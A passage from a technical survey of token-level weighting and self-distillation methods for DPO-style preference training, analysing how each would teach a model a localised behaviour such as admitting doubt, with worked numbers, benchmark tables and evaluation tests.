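Here $\pi^+_t$ and $\pi^-_t$ are the probabilities that the two models give to token t, and k and μ are constants. Liu and colleagues keep $d_t$ between a lower and an upper limit so that no token dominates. The constant μ is positive for the chosen response, which concentrates the loss on its good tokens, and negative for the rejected response, which concentrates the loss on its bad tokens. They use these weights in TDPO's objective.

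When Dutulescu and colleagues reimplemented the method, they set μ to 1 or −1 and the limits to −0.5 and 1.5. Suppose the good model gives "though" a probability of 0.06 and the bad model gives it 0.01. The logarithm of their ratio is 1.79, which the upper limit reduces to 1.5. With k at 1, the weight is 4.5. A word to which both models give the same probability has a weight of 1.

Liu and colleagues tried three ways to obtain the two models: giving one model opposite prompts, fine-tuning separate models on the chosen and rejected responses, and running DPO once with the original labels and once with the labels reversed. The pair of DPO runs worked best. Prompting worked better on text written by language models than on other text.

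Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, also use opposite prompts but keep the ordinary margin. They ask a model to rewrite a response to make it better, then to make it worse, and compare the probabilities it gives to each token of the existing response under the two instructions:

$$\hat r_t = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x_{\text{better}}, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x_{\text{worse}}, y_{<t})}\right) - 0.5$$

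This token reward lies between −0.5 and 0.5. If "though" is four times as likely under the first instruction as under the second, its reward is 0.3. A separate loss term, weighted by α, raises the probability of tokens with positive rewards and lowers the probability of tokens with negative ones.

Zhou and colleagues multiply this term by σ(−m), so that it doesn't overwhelm the DPO loss. As a result, the combined gradient for a chosen token has the factor

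$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,(1+\alpha\,\hat r_t)$$

and for a rejected token the factor in brackets is $1-\alpha\,\hat r_t$. The method therefore acts like a set of token weights, even though none appears in the margin. It also means that the token-level signal fades as the pair saturates. At a margin of 4, it has 3.6% of its initial strength.

Zhou and colleagues report gains over DPO of up to 3.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.4 on Arena-Hard. Their prompt defines a better answer as helpful, correct, coherent and concise. A hedge adds words, so it could receive a negative reward under this prompt. A developer would need to replace that definition with one about admitting justified doubt.

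### Weights from attention or position

Attention is the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. Huang and colleagues show the reference model both responses and ask which is better. The model replies with a single letter, and they record how strongly its last layer attends from that letter to each token of the responses. They repeat this with the responses in the opposite order and average the results. If $a_t$ is a token's share of the attention within its response, its weight is

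$$w_t = |y|\,a_t$$

Huang and colleagues reset the first token's weight to the average because models attend heavily to that token regardless of its content. The remaining weights are still very uneven. In a typical response, the most heavily weighted token has about 33 times the average weight. They set β to 0.005, which reduces the early saturation that such large weights would cause at a β of 0.1.

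The words with the largest average weights are mostly verdicts, such as "Yes", "No", "True" and "Neutral". For one of the two models, they also include fragments of negations such as "doesn't". This is encouraging for behaviours that resemble a verdict, but it doesn't show that the attention would fall on "fairly sure".

| Starting model and method | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
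|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, DPO | 22.9% | 6.54 | 38.5% |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, attention weights | 21.6% | 6.52 | 49.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO | 49.0% | 6.73 | 54.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, attention weights | 60.8% | 7.19 | 52.1% |

On MT-Bench, a judge model grades answers out of 10. The largest gain appears on a different benchmark for each model, and each model also scores slightly below its DPO-trained version on at least one benchmark. TDPO scored well below DPO on almost every measure in the same comparison. However, Huang and colleagues took tuned settings from earlier work for DPO but not for TDPO.

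Huang and colleagues also asked the model to divide each response into parts and rate the importance of each part from 1 to 5. This raised the Arena-Hard score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 61.4% but lowered the AlpacaEval score to 58.0%. Most examples were unusable because the model couldn't reproduce the text accurately. That left about 10,000 for training, so they made five passes over the data instead of one. When the behaviour is a hedge, a rating for the whole clause may be enough.

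Weights can also depend on position alone. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, give the token at position t the weight

$$w_t = \gamma^t, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

The method is called D²PO. Its rationale is that DPO changes a model's predictions most near the start of a response, and that later tokens are easier to predict once the beginning is right. Its reported gains over DPO are 5.9 to 8.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.3 to 9.7 points on Arena-Hard.

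How this weighting affects a localised behaviour depends on where the behaviour appears. With γ at 0.98 and a response of 200 tokens, a six-word hedge has 11.6% of the total weight at the start and 0.23% at the end, compared with 3% in either position under DPO. Putting the hedge last helps shared text cancel in a minimal pair, but with these weights it would nearly remove the hedge from the loss.

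Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, use a simpler rule that cuts the longer response to the length of the shorter one. This is equivalent to giving tokens a weight of 1 before the cut and 0 after it. With DPO, the rule raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate of two base models by 11.8 and 11.5 points. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it raised the win rate by 4.5 points but lowered the Arena-Hard score from 36.3% to 29.1%.

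According to a reward model, cutting the responses preserved their ranking in 91% to 99% of cases, depending on the data. Pairs that differ only by a hedge could easily be among the exceptions. If the chosen response is the rejected one plus a final "though I am only fairly sure", the cut removes exactly those words. The two texts are then identical, so the pair has no gradient.

### Weights that change as the model learns

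The weights can also come from DPO's implicit reward for each token, which is β times the token's log-ratio. This reward requires no second model, but it changes throughout training, so Zhao and colleagues update the weights at every step in Se-DPO.

They start from a statistical argument. Suppose each token's implicit reward is its true reward $r_t^*$ plus independent noise with variance $\sigma_t^2$. The weights that give the least noisy margin for a fixed amount of signal are

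$$w_t \propto \frac{|r_t^*|}{\sigma_t^2}$$

Neither quantity is observable. Zhao and colleagues use the current implicit reward in place of the true one, and the reference model's uncertainty about the next token in place of the noise. A small neural network learns to combine these two into a weight, and the weights in each response average 1. This adds about 7% to the training time.

This is a problem for a decision token such as "though". It appears where several continuations are plausible, so the formula reduces its weight until its implicit reward has grown. The network can learn a different rule, but it trains on the same preference loss as the model, so it can lower that loss by moving weight to tokens whose log-ratios already separate the two responses, even if those tokens don't express the intended behaviour.

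| Model and scorer of the training data | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, Se-DPO | MT-Bench, DPO | MT-Bench, Se-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, PairRM | 41.7% | 47.2% | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ArmoRM | 40.8% | 50.6% | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ArmoRM | 29.6% | 34.2% | 7.9 | 8.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ArmoRM | 40.8% | 44.4% | 8.0 | 7.9 |

The setting with the largest gain on AlpacaEval 2, 9.8 points, also had the largest fall on MT-Bench. Answers in that setting were about 21% longer than DPO's, but the gain was still 9.2 points after adjusting for length. Zhao and colleagues break down the MT-Bench score by category for the first setting, where the model scored 9.6 for writing but 3.9 for mathematics and 4.6 for coding. They do not explain the trade-off, but it suggests that the weights favour features that a judge model scores highly in open-ended answers,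 and a short admission of doubt may not be one of them.

### Weights from agreement between gradients

Dutulescu and colleagues try to predict what lowering a token's probability would do to the rest of the model. In GAW-PO, they compute the gradient $g_t$ that would make each rejected token likelier, and compare it with the gradients of chosen responses. If the two point the same way, penalising the token would also make good text less likely, so the token gets a smaller weight:

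$$s_t = \max\big(g_t \cdot g_{\text{pair}},\; g_t \cdot g_{\text{global}}\big), \qquad u_t = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_j |s_j|}\right)$$

Here $g_{\text{pair}}$ comes from the chosen response in the same pair, and $g_{\text{global}}$ is the average over all chosen responses. The chosen tokens keep a weight of 1. Full gradients for every token would take too much computation, so the researchers compute gradients for a much smaller set of parameters that captures the main directions of each weight matrix. The calculation took 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, but its result can be reused for any number of runs on the same data.

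In three examples from the paper, high weights often fall on decision tokens. One rejected response invented a drug combination that included the gene ASS1. The first part of the gene's name had a high weight, while the rest had a low one because it followed almost automatically. The word "acid" had a high weight where it was wrong and a low one where it was right.

The formula limits how selective the weights can be. The fraction inside σ lies between −1 and 1, so every weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Even if the six words of certainty had the highest possible weight and the other 194 tokens the lowest, they would have only about 8% of the total weight.

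Gradient agreement can also give the wrong answer at a decision token. At a single position, the inner product between the logit gradients for "and" and "though" is

$$\sum_v p_v^2 - p_{\text{and}} - p_{\text{though}}$$

where $p_v$ is the current probability of token v. If a full stop has a probability of 0.6, "and" 0.3 and "though" 0.02, the result is +0.13. Raising either word takes probability from the full stop, so the gradients agree and "and" looks worth protecting. If the remaining probability were spread over many words instead, the result would be −0.23. This considers one position only, but it shows that two competing words can have compatible gradients.

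Dutulescu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and tested it on mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. GAW-PO averaged 41.99 across 11 benchmarks, 0.97 points above DPO, and scored best of the methods tested on 8 of them. On GPQA it scored 29.8, below both DPO (33.3) and the model without preference training (31.5).

The 0.97-point gain is weak evidence that the weights help, because GAW-PO ran at five times DPO's learning rate. At the same learning rate, the two methods performed similarly at the β of 0.1 used in the main comparison, but they differed at low β. DPO performed best around 0.02 and had lost almost all its ability at 0.002, where GAW-PO achieved its highest average, 47.82. This matters for localised behaviours because a developer can lower β to delay saturation, but damage to the rest of the text normally limits how far they can lower it.

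Part of this stability comes simply from weakening the push against rejected responses. The researchers tested this at a β of 0.002:

| Weights of the rejected tokens | Average of 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ (coding) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient agreement, one average direction | 47.82 | 75.35 |
| Gradient agreement, two average directions | 46.60 | 63.01 |
| 0.489 for every token | 45.73 | 62.40 |
| Random between 0 and 1 | 44.46 | 53.88 |

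Giving every token the same weight recovered most of what DPO had lost. Gradient agreement added another 2.09 points, but more than half of that came from HumanEval+. Grouping the chosen responses into two clusters removed nearly all the HumanEval+ advantage, while using four or eight clusters restored it. Selecting tokens therefore helped in these runs, but the benefit was sensitive to small changes in the method.

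Treating the two responses in a minimal pair unequally, as APO-zero also does, stops the gradients of their shared text from fully cancelling. If chosen tokens have a weight of 1 and rejected tokens about 0.5, about half of the chosen response's gradient on the shared text remains. Weights designed for independently written answers can therefore undo part of the benefit of a minimal pair.

### Weights from a model that has not learned the behaviour

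Most of these weights depend on a model's current estimate of which tokens matter. If the model barely responds to the hedge, the hedge won't get extra weight, and the training signal for learning it will be no stronger than before.

The problem is clearest for implicit rewards, which are all zero before training begins. Zhao and colleagues therefore use ordinary DPO for the first 4% of training. Without that stage, their 3-billion-parameter model's Arena-Hard score fell from 28.8% to 22.1%, slightly below DPO's. But this stage has DPO's faults. In the earlier example, one training step gives friendliness almost nine times as much weight as a rare hedge. If token weights then follow the implicit rewards, friendly words also get almost nine times the hedge's weight in any response that contains both.

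Updating the weights can correct early mistakes only if the model eventually learns to identify the hedge. Only about a third of the tokens in the top fifth by Se-DPO weight early in training were still in that group at the end. Weights fixed after the initial stage improved on DPO by just 0.4 to 0.6 points on AlpacaEval 2. Early weights are evidently a poor guide, but the experiment can't show whether later weights select the tokens that decided the labels.

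Token weights estimated by contrasting two models can have the same fault. Suppose one DPO run raises the log-probability of every chosen token by 0.1 nat, and a run with reversed labels lowers it by 0.1. The log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities is then 0.2 for all 200 tokens, so each token gets a weight of 1.22. Because the weights are equal, the method is the same as ordinary DPO after rescaling.

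A method designed to resist wrong labels may even suppress the hedge. *PORT: Preference Optimization via Robust Token-Level Reweighting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ranks the probabilities of all tokens in a batch, then compares the ranks of the chosen and rejected tokens at each position. If the rejected token ranks much higher, PORT treats the position as a likely labelling error and reduces its weight. At the decision token, the rejected "and" has a probability of 0.3 and the chosen "though" 0.02. This gap fits PORT's criterion for a labelling error, but it also occurs when the model has not yet learned the behaviour. Comparing by position is also hard to interpret unless the two responses line up word for word, since the fiftieth tokens of two separate answers have little to do with each other.

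Solving this problem requires information from outside the preference training. A developer can mark the clause directly, or use Pivotal Token Search to measure which tokens change the outcome. Comparing two prompts takes less work. A model that rarely hedges by default may hedge readily when instructed to. If it gives "though" a probability of 0.5 when told to admit doubt and 0.01 when told to sound certain, the contrast is large before any training. With the limits above, TIS-DPO would turn this contrast into a weight of 4.5.

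### A target for every token

If a prompted model already hedges in the right places, its predictions can serve as training targets as well as weights. In on-policy distillation, the model being trained, called the student, writes an answer. A second model, the teacher, computes its own next-token probabilities at every position in that answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. "On-policy" means that the student, rather than the teacher, wrote the text.

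A common loss is the backward KL divergence at each position, summed over the answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log\frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{q(v \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

Here v runs over the vocabulary and q is the teacher. In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the same model with extra information c in its prompt, such as an instruction to admit doubt when the evidence is inconclusive:

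$$q(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid c, x, y_{<t})$$

The student doesn't see c, so it has to learn to behave as if the instruction were always there.

Suppose the student has just written its diagnosis of the brakes. The table gives the student's and the teacher's next-token probabilities, followed by the push on each logit under two versions of the loss. The forward divergence swaps the student and the teacher within the sum over v.

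| Next token | Student | Teacher | Push, backward divergence | Push, forward divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "though" | 0.02 | 0.70 | +0.10 | +0.68 |
| "and" | 0.30 | 0.02 | −0.39 | −0.28 |
| Full stop | 0.60 | 0.20 | +0.18 | −0.40 |
| All others together | 0.08 | 0.08 | +0.11 | 0 |

Both versions raise the probability of "though" and lower that of "and", although the student wrote neither word in most of its answers. A DPO pair can do this only if someone has supplied a response that contains the hedge. Neither change depends on how well the student matches the teacher on other tokens, so no shared factor can saturate before the student learns the hedge.

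However, the two versions begin very differently. The backward divergence multiplies each push by the student's probability for the token, so a rare word moves slowly. At first it mainly suppresses "and", and the full stop gains more than "though". Once "and" is rare, the push on the full stop turns negative, while "though" continues to rise. The forward push is the teacher's probability minus the student's, which is almost seven times as large for "though".

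Some implementations save memory by comparing the two models only on the token the student wrote. This gives the same gradient on average as the full backward divergence, but the student writes "though" at only one visit in 50. At the other 49, the signal only discourages the token the student wrote instead.

Self-distillation also targets the behaviour without separate weights. Where the instruction doesn't change the model's prediction, the two distributions match and the loss is zero. But an instruction usually changes other things too. At the decision token, the backward divergence is 1.40 nats. If the instruction also added 0.005 nats at each of the 194 other tokens, they would contribute 0.97 nats, or 41% of the total from these positions. An instruction that makes the model friendlier as well as less certain would train both traits into the model, much as a confound does in preference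 data.

### When the student never reaches the right context

The loss covers only positions in the student's own answers. If the student never writes the text that should come before the behaviour, the teacher cannot correct what the student would write next.

This problem is sometimes temporary. In the version of the running example where all six words start at a probability of 0.02, the student would initially reach the last word of the hedge about once in 300 million visits to the first. But the teacher raises the first word's probability, so the student reaches the second position more often and can learn the clause from left to right. In the more plausible version, the later words are already likely and only the probability of "though" needs to change.

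The problem lasts longer when the right context depends on earlier choices that the student almost never makes. Suppose a justified hedge should follow a comparison of two possible faults, and the student makes that comparison in one answer in 1,000. Only about 12% of batches of 128 answers would contain the comparison. The teacher could encourage it at an earlier token, but under the backward divergence that push is also tiny if the student gives the necessary word almost no probability. If the student gives the word a probability of one in a million and the teacher gives it 70%, the push is about 0.000015, compared with 0.7 under the forward divergence.

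The student's text also affects the teacher's predictions. If the answer has already called the disc "definitely warped", a later hedge would contradict it, and even an instructed teacher may not add one. The word to correct is then "definitely". Whether training corrects that word depends on the probability the teacher gives it, since many implementations credit each token only for its own divergence and not for its effect on later tokens.

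A developer can reduce these problems by first training the student to imitate some of the teacher's answers, which introduces the missing contexts. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes this order for Alibaba's smaller Qwen3 models, which first learned to imitate a larger model's answers and then went through on-policy distillation. In the report's comparison on an 8-billion-parameter model, on-policy distillation gave better results in mathematics and coding than reinforcement learning and used about a tenth of the GPU time. The developer can also start the student partway through an answer, just before the point where the behaviour should appear. The training questions must include some that call for doubt, because a teacher can't show when to hedge if every question has a clear answer.

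*On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a post from Thinking Machines Lab, describes a way to restore behaviours that later training has damaged. The researchers fine-tuned a model on a company's internal documents, which made it worse at following instructions. They then used the earlier version of the model as the teacher and recovered most of the lost ability while keeping the new knowledge. The same procedure might restore a hedge that training on ordinary preference pairs had removed.

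Self-distillation can't teach a behaviour that the prompted model doesn't show. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) put a worked demonstration in the teacher's prompt and trained the student without it. The student learned new skills and forgot less than under ordinary fine-tuning, but this advantage depended on how well the model could use the demonstration. The smallest model gained nothing over fine-tuning. For hedging, the teacher must also distinguish conclusive from inconclusive evidence. If the instruction makes it add "though I am only fairly sure" to every answer, the student will learn to do the same.

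## Testing whether the behaviour was learned

A model can fail to learn to hedge even when the loss falls, the margin grows, and it ranks most held-out pairs (pairs kept back from training) correctly. Held-out pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs, so a confound that predicts the label in one set also predicts it in the other.

In the earlier example, the chosen response is friendlier in 60% of pairs, and one pair in 43 contains a hedge, always in the chosen response. A model that relies only on friendliness ranks 60% of held-out pairs correctly. If it also learns to always prefer the hedged response, its accuracy rises only to 60.9%, a difference few developers would notice.

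A behaviour can decline while overall results improve. *Forward versus Backward* (2026) compares DPO training on forward reasoning with DPO training on backward verification, in which a model checks its own answers. Before training, the model flagged 67.8% of its errors. Training raised accuracy, but the share of errors the model flagged fell to 44.7% after forward training and 46.3% after backward training. The paper suggests that learning to prefer responses marked as correct may have made the models generally more confident. The remaining errors may also have been harder to spot. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the decline.

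Four tests measure the behaviour more directly. Each misses something.

### The share of the margin on behaviour tokens

A developer who has marked the behaviour tokens can add up their log-ratios separately and compare the sum with the whole margin. In the saturated example, the twelve words about confidence contribute 0.12 to a margin of 4.0, or 3%. They also make up 3% of the tokens, so training has affected them no more than the other tokens on average.

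Real training changes tokens less evenly than this. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) compared token probabilities in DPO-trained models with those in their reference models. Most probabilities fell, and a small portion of tokens changed far more than the rest. Lowering β enlarged that portion. It also made the models' answers longer, which the paper interprets as a learned preference for length. A margin can therefore come mostly from a few tokens unrelated to the intended behaviour.

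A high share is also limited evidence. If a minimal pair ends with the clause about confidence, the share is always 100%, whatever the model has learned. The table compares four training results for the version of the example where "though" starts at 0.02 and the model hedges in 1.2% of answers. The last three rows count only the choice between "though" and "and".

| What training changed | Margin | Share on behaviour tokens | Probability of "though" | Answers with the full hedge |
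|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens, by the same amount | 4.0 | 3% | 0.022 | 2.2% |
| Only the logit of "and" fell | 1.0 | 100% | 0.029 | 1.7% |
| Both words became less likely | 1.0 | 100% | 0.007 | 0.4% |
| "Though" rose and "and" fell | 1.0 | 100% | 0.81 | 48% |

The share separates the first row from the others, but it can't distinguish a model that hedges in almost half its answers from one that has nearly stopped hedging. It can also exceed 100% if the other tokens reduce the margin, so a developer should record the two amounts as well as their ratio.

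### Crossing the behaviour with style

To separate hedging from friendliness, a developer can write four answers to each held-out question, one for each combination of hedged or certain and friendly or curt. The table shows the implicit rewards that a model might give them if it had learned mostly friendliness. The values are relative to the curt, certain answer.

| | Friendly | Curt |
|---|---|---|
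| Hedged | 3.12 | 0.12 |
| Certain | 3.00 | 0 |

An ordinary held-out pair compares the top left answer with the bottom right one, and the model ranks it correctly by a margin of 3.12. The other diagonal compares a curt hedge with a friendly claim of certainty, and the model ranks that pair wrongly by 2.88. Comparing answers in the same column isolates the effect of the hedge, which is only 0.12. The model still ranks these pairs correctly every time, so the developer needs to check the size of the margin as well as the accuracy.

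The set should include questions with conclusive evidence, where the model should prefer the certain answer. Without them, a model that prefers hedges everywhere would get a perfect score. Comparing the two columns also shows whether the model prefers a hedge only in friendly text.

The main weakness of this test is that the developer has to think of each confound in advance. Crossing hedging with friendliness doesn't test for the effect of length or bold headings, and each additional feature doubles the number of answers to write. The test also uses supplied text, so it can't show how often the model hedges in its own answers.

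### The probability of the decision token

This test measures the probability that the model assigns to "though" before and after training, given a question and an answer that stops where the hedge could begin. It needs no sampling, so it can detect a change as small as the one from 0.02 to 0.022. It also distinguishes between the last three rows of the earlier table, including likelihood displacement.

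The log-ratio alone doesn't show how common "though" has become, so the absolute probability also matters. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that DPO rewards improvement over the reference model instead of training the model to match how often a token should occur, which pushes it towards overconfidence in preferred outputs. A model trained to hedge could therefore admit doubt in almost every answer. To check for this, the developer should also measure the probability of "though" on conclusive questions, where it should stay low.

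Tracking one word may wrongly suggest that the hedge is gone, because the model can word the hedge differently. A developer can add up the probabilities of several words that could begin the hedge, although a word such as "but" may also introduce something unrelated. Sampling a few continuations after each word would show whether a hedge follows.

The supplied text is a further limitation, because the model's own answers may never reach a point where a hedge makes sense.

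### Counting the behaviour in new answers

The most direct test is to have the trained model answer new questions, without instructing it to hedge, and count how often it hedges. This count includes hedges in any wording, however the model arrives at them, and measures what users will see.

Comparing how often a behaviour appears before and after training takes many samples when the behaviour is rare. Under the even shift in the saturated example, the hedging rate rises from one answer in 85 to one in 46. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 2,600 answers from each model. With only 200 answers from each, there would be two or three hedges before training and about four after, a difference that could easily be chance.

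The count also depends on the detector's accuracy. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of answers that contain no hedge, a model that hedges once in 85 answers appears to hedge in 2.2% of its answers, which is the true rate of the model that hedges once in 46. Reading a sample of the flagged answers by hand would reveal these errors.

A low count doesn't explain why training failed, but the other tests help. A 3% share of the margin points to saturation or a confound, while a high share with a falling probability of "though" points to displacement. A high count is a success only if the model hedges where it should, so the developer needs separate counts for conclusive and inconclusive questions.

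### Near-identical records in TAB-PO

TAB-PO is the closest experiment to the one this problem calls for. Fodeh and colleagues measured short labels in records that a model wrote itself. In one task, PV-Miner, the model has to mark passages in messages between patients and clinicians and give each passage a broad code and a more specific sub-code. In the other, SciERC, the model has to find technical terms in scientific text, the relations between them, and the places where two terms refer to the same thing (coreference).

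The tokens that determine the score make up about 20.0% of the output in PV-Miner and 13.4% in SciERC. The rest is punctuation, field names and other formatting. These behaviours are localised, but much less so than a six-word hedge in a 200-word answer.

In each pair, the chosen output is the correct record, and the rejected output is a copy with a small, realistic error that keeps the format valid. In one PV-Miner example, the correct record labels "Thank you for letting me know" as gratitude, and the rejected one labels it as a sign-off. Other rejected outputs omit a record, add an unsupported one or, in SciERC, reverse a relation. Experts curated 40% of the PV-Miner pairs, and the other 60% came from the fine-tuned model's confusions on validation messages. The two outputs in a pair therefore differ in little besides the error, and general writing style can't predict which one was chosen.

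TAB-PO adds a second term, which Fodeh and colleagues call a barrier, to the ordinary DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(m) + \lambda\,\frac{\sum_t g_t\,\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})\big]}{\max\big(1, \sum_t g_t\big)}$$

Here $g_t$ is 1 if the model gives token t of the correct record a probability below 0.87, and 0 otherwise. The second term is the average imitation loss over those uncertain tokens. In the standard setting, λ and β are both 0.5.

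If ten tokens fall below the threshold, the barrier multiplies the gradient of each by 0.05. DPO's shared factor starts at 0.25, five times as large, but drops to 0.009 when the margin reaches 4. The barrier's factor is then more than five times as large as DPO's. The barrier also trains uncertain tokens that come before the first difference between the two records, where DPO's gradients cancel exactly.

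Fodeh and colleagues tested six models, with three training runs for each result. They measured F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that it finds. The table shows each method's average change in F1, in points, from the fine-tuned model it started with. Among the methods in the table, IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss that aims for a fixed margin, and TI-DPO weights tokens by their importance, estimated from gradients.

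| Method | PV-Miner codes | PV-Miner sub-codes | SciERC relations | SciERC coreference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.6 | +1.5 |
| DPO-Positive | −0.3 | +0.8 | +1.4 | +2.1 |
| IPO | −42.3 | −44.4 | +0.6 | +1.7 |
| TDPO | −1.3 | −0.1 | +0.7 | +1.4 |
| TI-DPO | +0.4 | +0.8 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| TAB-PO | +4.5 | +6.2 | +7.9 | +10.1 |

IPO's collapse on PV-Miner alongside ordinary results on SciERC suggests an unsuitable setting, so it says little about squared losses in general. The results for individual models vary a good deal:

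| Model | Sub-codes, DPO | Sub-codes, TAB-PO | Relations, DPO | Relations, TAB-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | +1.0 | +8.4 | +0.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | +1.4 | +6.2 | +0.5 | +6.1 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | −0.4 | +2.6 | +1.2 | +5.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −1.6 | +7.1 | +2.7 | +15.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.9 | +4.8 | −0.2 | +8.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +3.8 | +8.4 | −1.3 | +4.0 |

Plain DPO improved results only slightly or made them worse in most of these cases, even though the pairs were already nearly minimal, so removing irrelevant differences was not enough.

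Fodeh and colleagues attribute the failure to gradient dilution and to falling probabilities for correct tokens. As evidence, they measured how much of the gradient came from label tokens, JSON punctuation and other formatting. A visible part of the updates in DPO and its variants went to punctuation and formatting, while more of TAB-PO's updates went to the labels. TAB-PO's barrier was most active on label tokens, especially early in training, and the margin between correct and incorrect records still grew.

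These measurements confirm that the barrier directs training to the labels. They don't establish that dilution caused DPO's poor results, because when most uncertain tokens are labels, any added imitation of uncertain tokens would shift the gradient in the same way.

### Preference or imitation?

The correct records are the same kind of data the models were fine-tuned on. TAB-PO's improvement could therefore come from more training on hard labels, with the preference pairs contributing little. Training with the barrier alone would test this, but the paper's ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, don't include that control or set λ to 0.

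They still offer some clues, all from Llama-3.2 3B. Its sub-code score was 69.6 after fine-tuning and 70.7 after plain DPO. With TAB-PO, the score was 77.0 at λ = 0.1, 78.1 at 0.5 and 80.8 at 2.0. Even a weak barrier accounted for most of the improvement over DPO, and a stronger one helped further on this task. On SciERC, raising λ from 0.5 to 2.0 made almost no difference to relations.

Varying the rejected records gives better evidence of how much the preference term helps, since the barrier never uses them. Replacing the usual rejected records with expert-chosen ones lowered the sub-code score by 1.1 points. Using only extra or only missing records lowered it by 0.3 or less. These effects are small compared with TAB-PO's total gain of 8.4 points. Using three rejected records per message raised the score by 4.5 points, but this also pairs each correct record with three errors, which may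 have given the barrier more training on the correct record.

In one ablation, lowering the threshold from 0.87 to 0.25 reduced the score to 48.6, far below both DPO and the fine-tuned model. This is hard to explain, because fewer tokens activate the barrier at the lower threshold, so one might expect a result close to plain DPO's. A possible reason is that the barrier averages over the tokens below the threshold. If only one token falls below it, that token receives the full weight of 0.5 instead of a tenth of it, and a correct label that the model gives a probability below 0.25 is likely to be unusual or disputed.

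Fodeh and colleagues also tried giving label tokens more weight in the margin, which is the most direct way to counter dilution. With the barrier already in place, this added 1.5 points for sub-codes and 0.4 each for codes and relations. These figures suggest that dilution was a minor part of the problem, though it may have mattered more without the barrier.

The barrier would be less selective in ordinary prose than in JSON. After fine-tuning, a model is nearly certain of most JSON punctuation, so the threshold picks out the labels. In the running example, the other 194 tokens have a typical probability of 0.6, which is also below 0.87. If all of them had that probability, the barrier would cover all 200 tokens and "though" would get 1/200 of the barrier's weight. A developer would have to restrict the barrier to the clause about confidence.

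### Masking sentences by their accuracy

In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied factual errors in longer answers. They sampled several answers to each question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used an annotation model, ANAH-v2, to label each sentence as accurate or not. The answer with the highest share of accurate sentences became the chosen response, and the one with the lowest became the rejected response.

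A chosen answer may still contain false sentences, and a rejected one usually contains true ones. Mask-DPO gives these sentences a weight of 0, so the margin counts only the true sentences in the chosen answer and the false ones in the rejected answer. The researchers trained on 8,046 questions and tested on 177 others about different topics. ANAH-v2 had labelled the training data as well as scoring the test answers, so they also checked the answers with a second evaluator, FactScore.

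| Training | True sentences | False sentences | Accuracy, ANAH-v2 | Accuracy, FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 461 | 476 | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| Plain DPO | 447 | 206 | 68.4% | 23.4% |
| Mask-DPO | 548 | 161 | 77.5% | 25.6% |

Plain DPO produced about two thirds of the total improvement according to both evaluators. Using one label per pair, it removed more than half of the false sentences and almost none of the true ones. Sequence-level training clearly worked here, even though the behaviour varies from sentence to sentence.

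However, the behaviour was common. About half of the original model's sentences were false, so much of each response was relevant to the label. The same model also wrote both responses, which removed differences in style between generators. Neither advantage applies to a hedge that appears once in 85 answers.

The extra benefit from the mask has two possible causes. Mask-DPO stops training the model on sentences that contradict the label, but it also reduces the number of tokens that contribute to the margin. If the mask removes half of each 200-token response, a shift spread evenly across the remaining tokens has to reach 0.2 nat per token, instead of 0.1, before the margin is 4. A random mask of the same size would be a useful control because it would delay saturation just as much. The paper compares only training with and without the mask.

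A further experiment shows that masking doesn't protect against confounds. Gu and colleagues gave the model a reference document when it wrote the chosen answers, but not when it wrote the rejected ones. The chosen answers should have been more accurate, yet training reduced the model's accuracy from 49.2% to 39.4%. The trained model wrote about 2,200 sentences on the test questions, up from 937 before training, and well over half were false. Gu and colleagues attribute the failure to the mismatch between the prompts. Plausibly, the model learned to write answers as detailed as those it had written with a document, and invented the details when it didn't have one.

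When ANAH-v2 picked the best of 16 answers from the original model, the selected answers scored 73.4%, compared with 70.7% for single answers from the Mask-DPO model under the same sampling settings. The original model could therefore already produce accurate answers fairly often, and preference training could reinforce them. Covering more topics with roughly the same number of training questions also improved accuracy, from 65.0% with three questions on each of 894 topics to 69.0% with one question on each of 2,682 topics.

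### Errors in code and image descriptions

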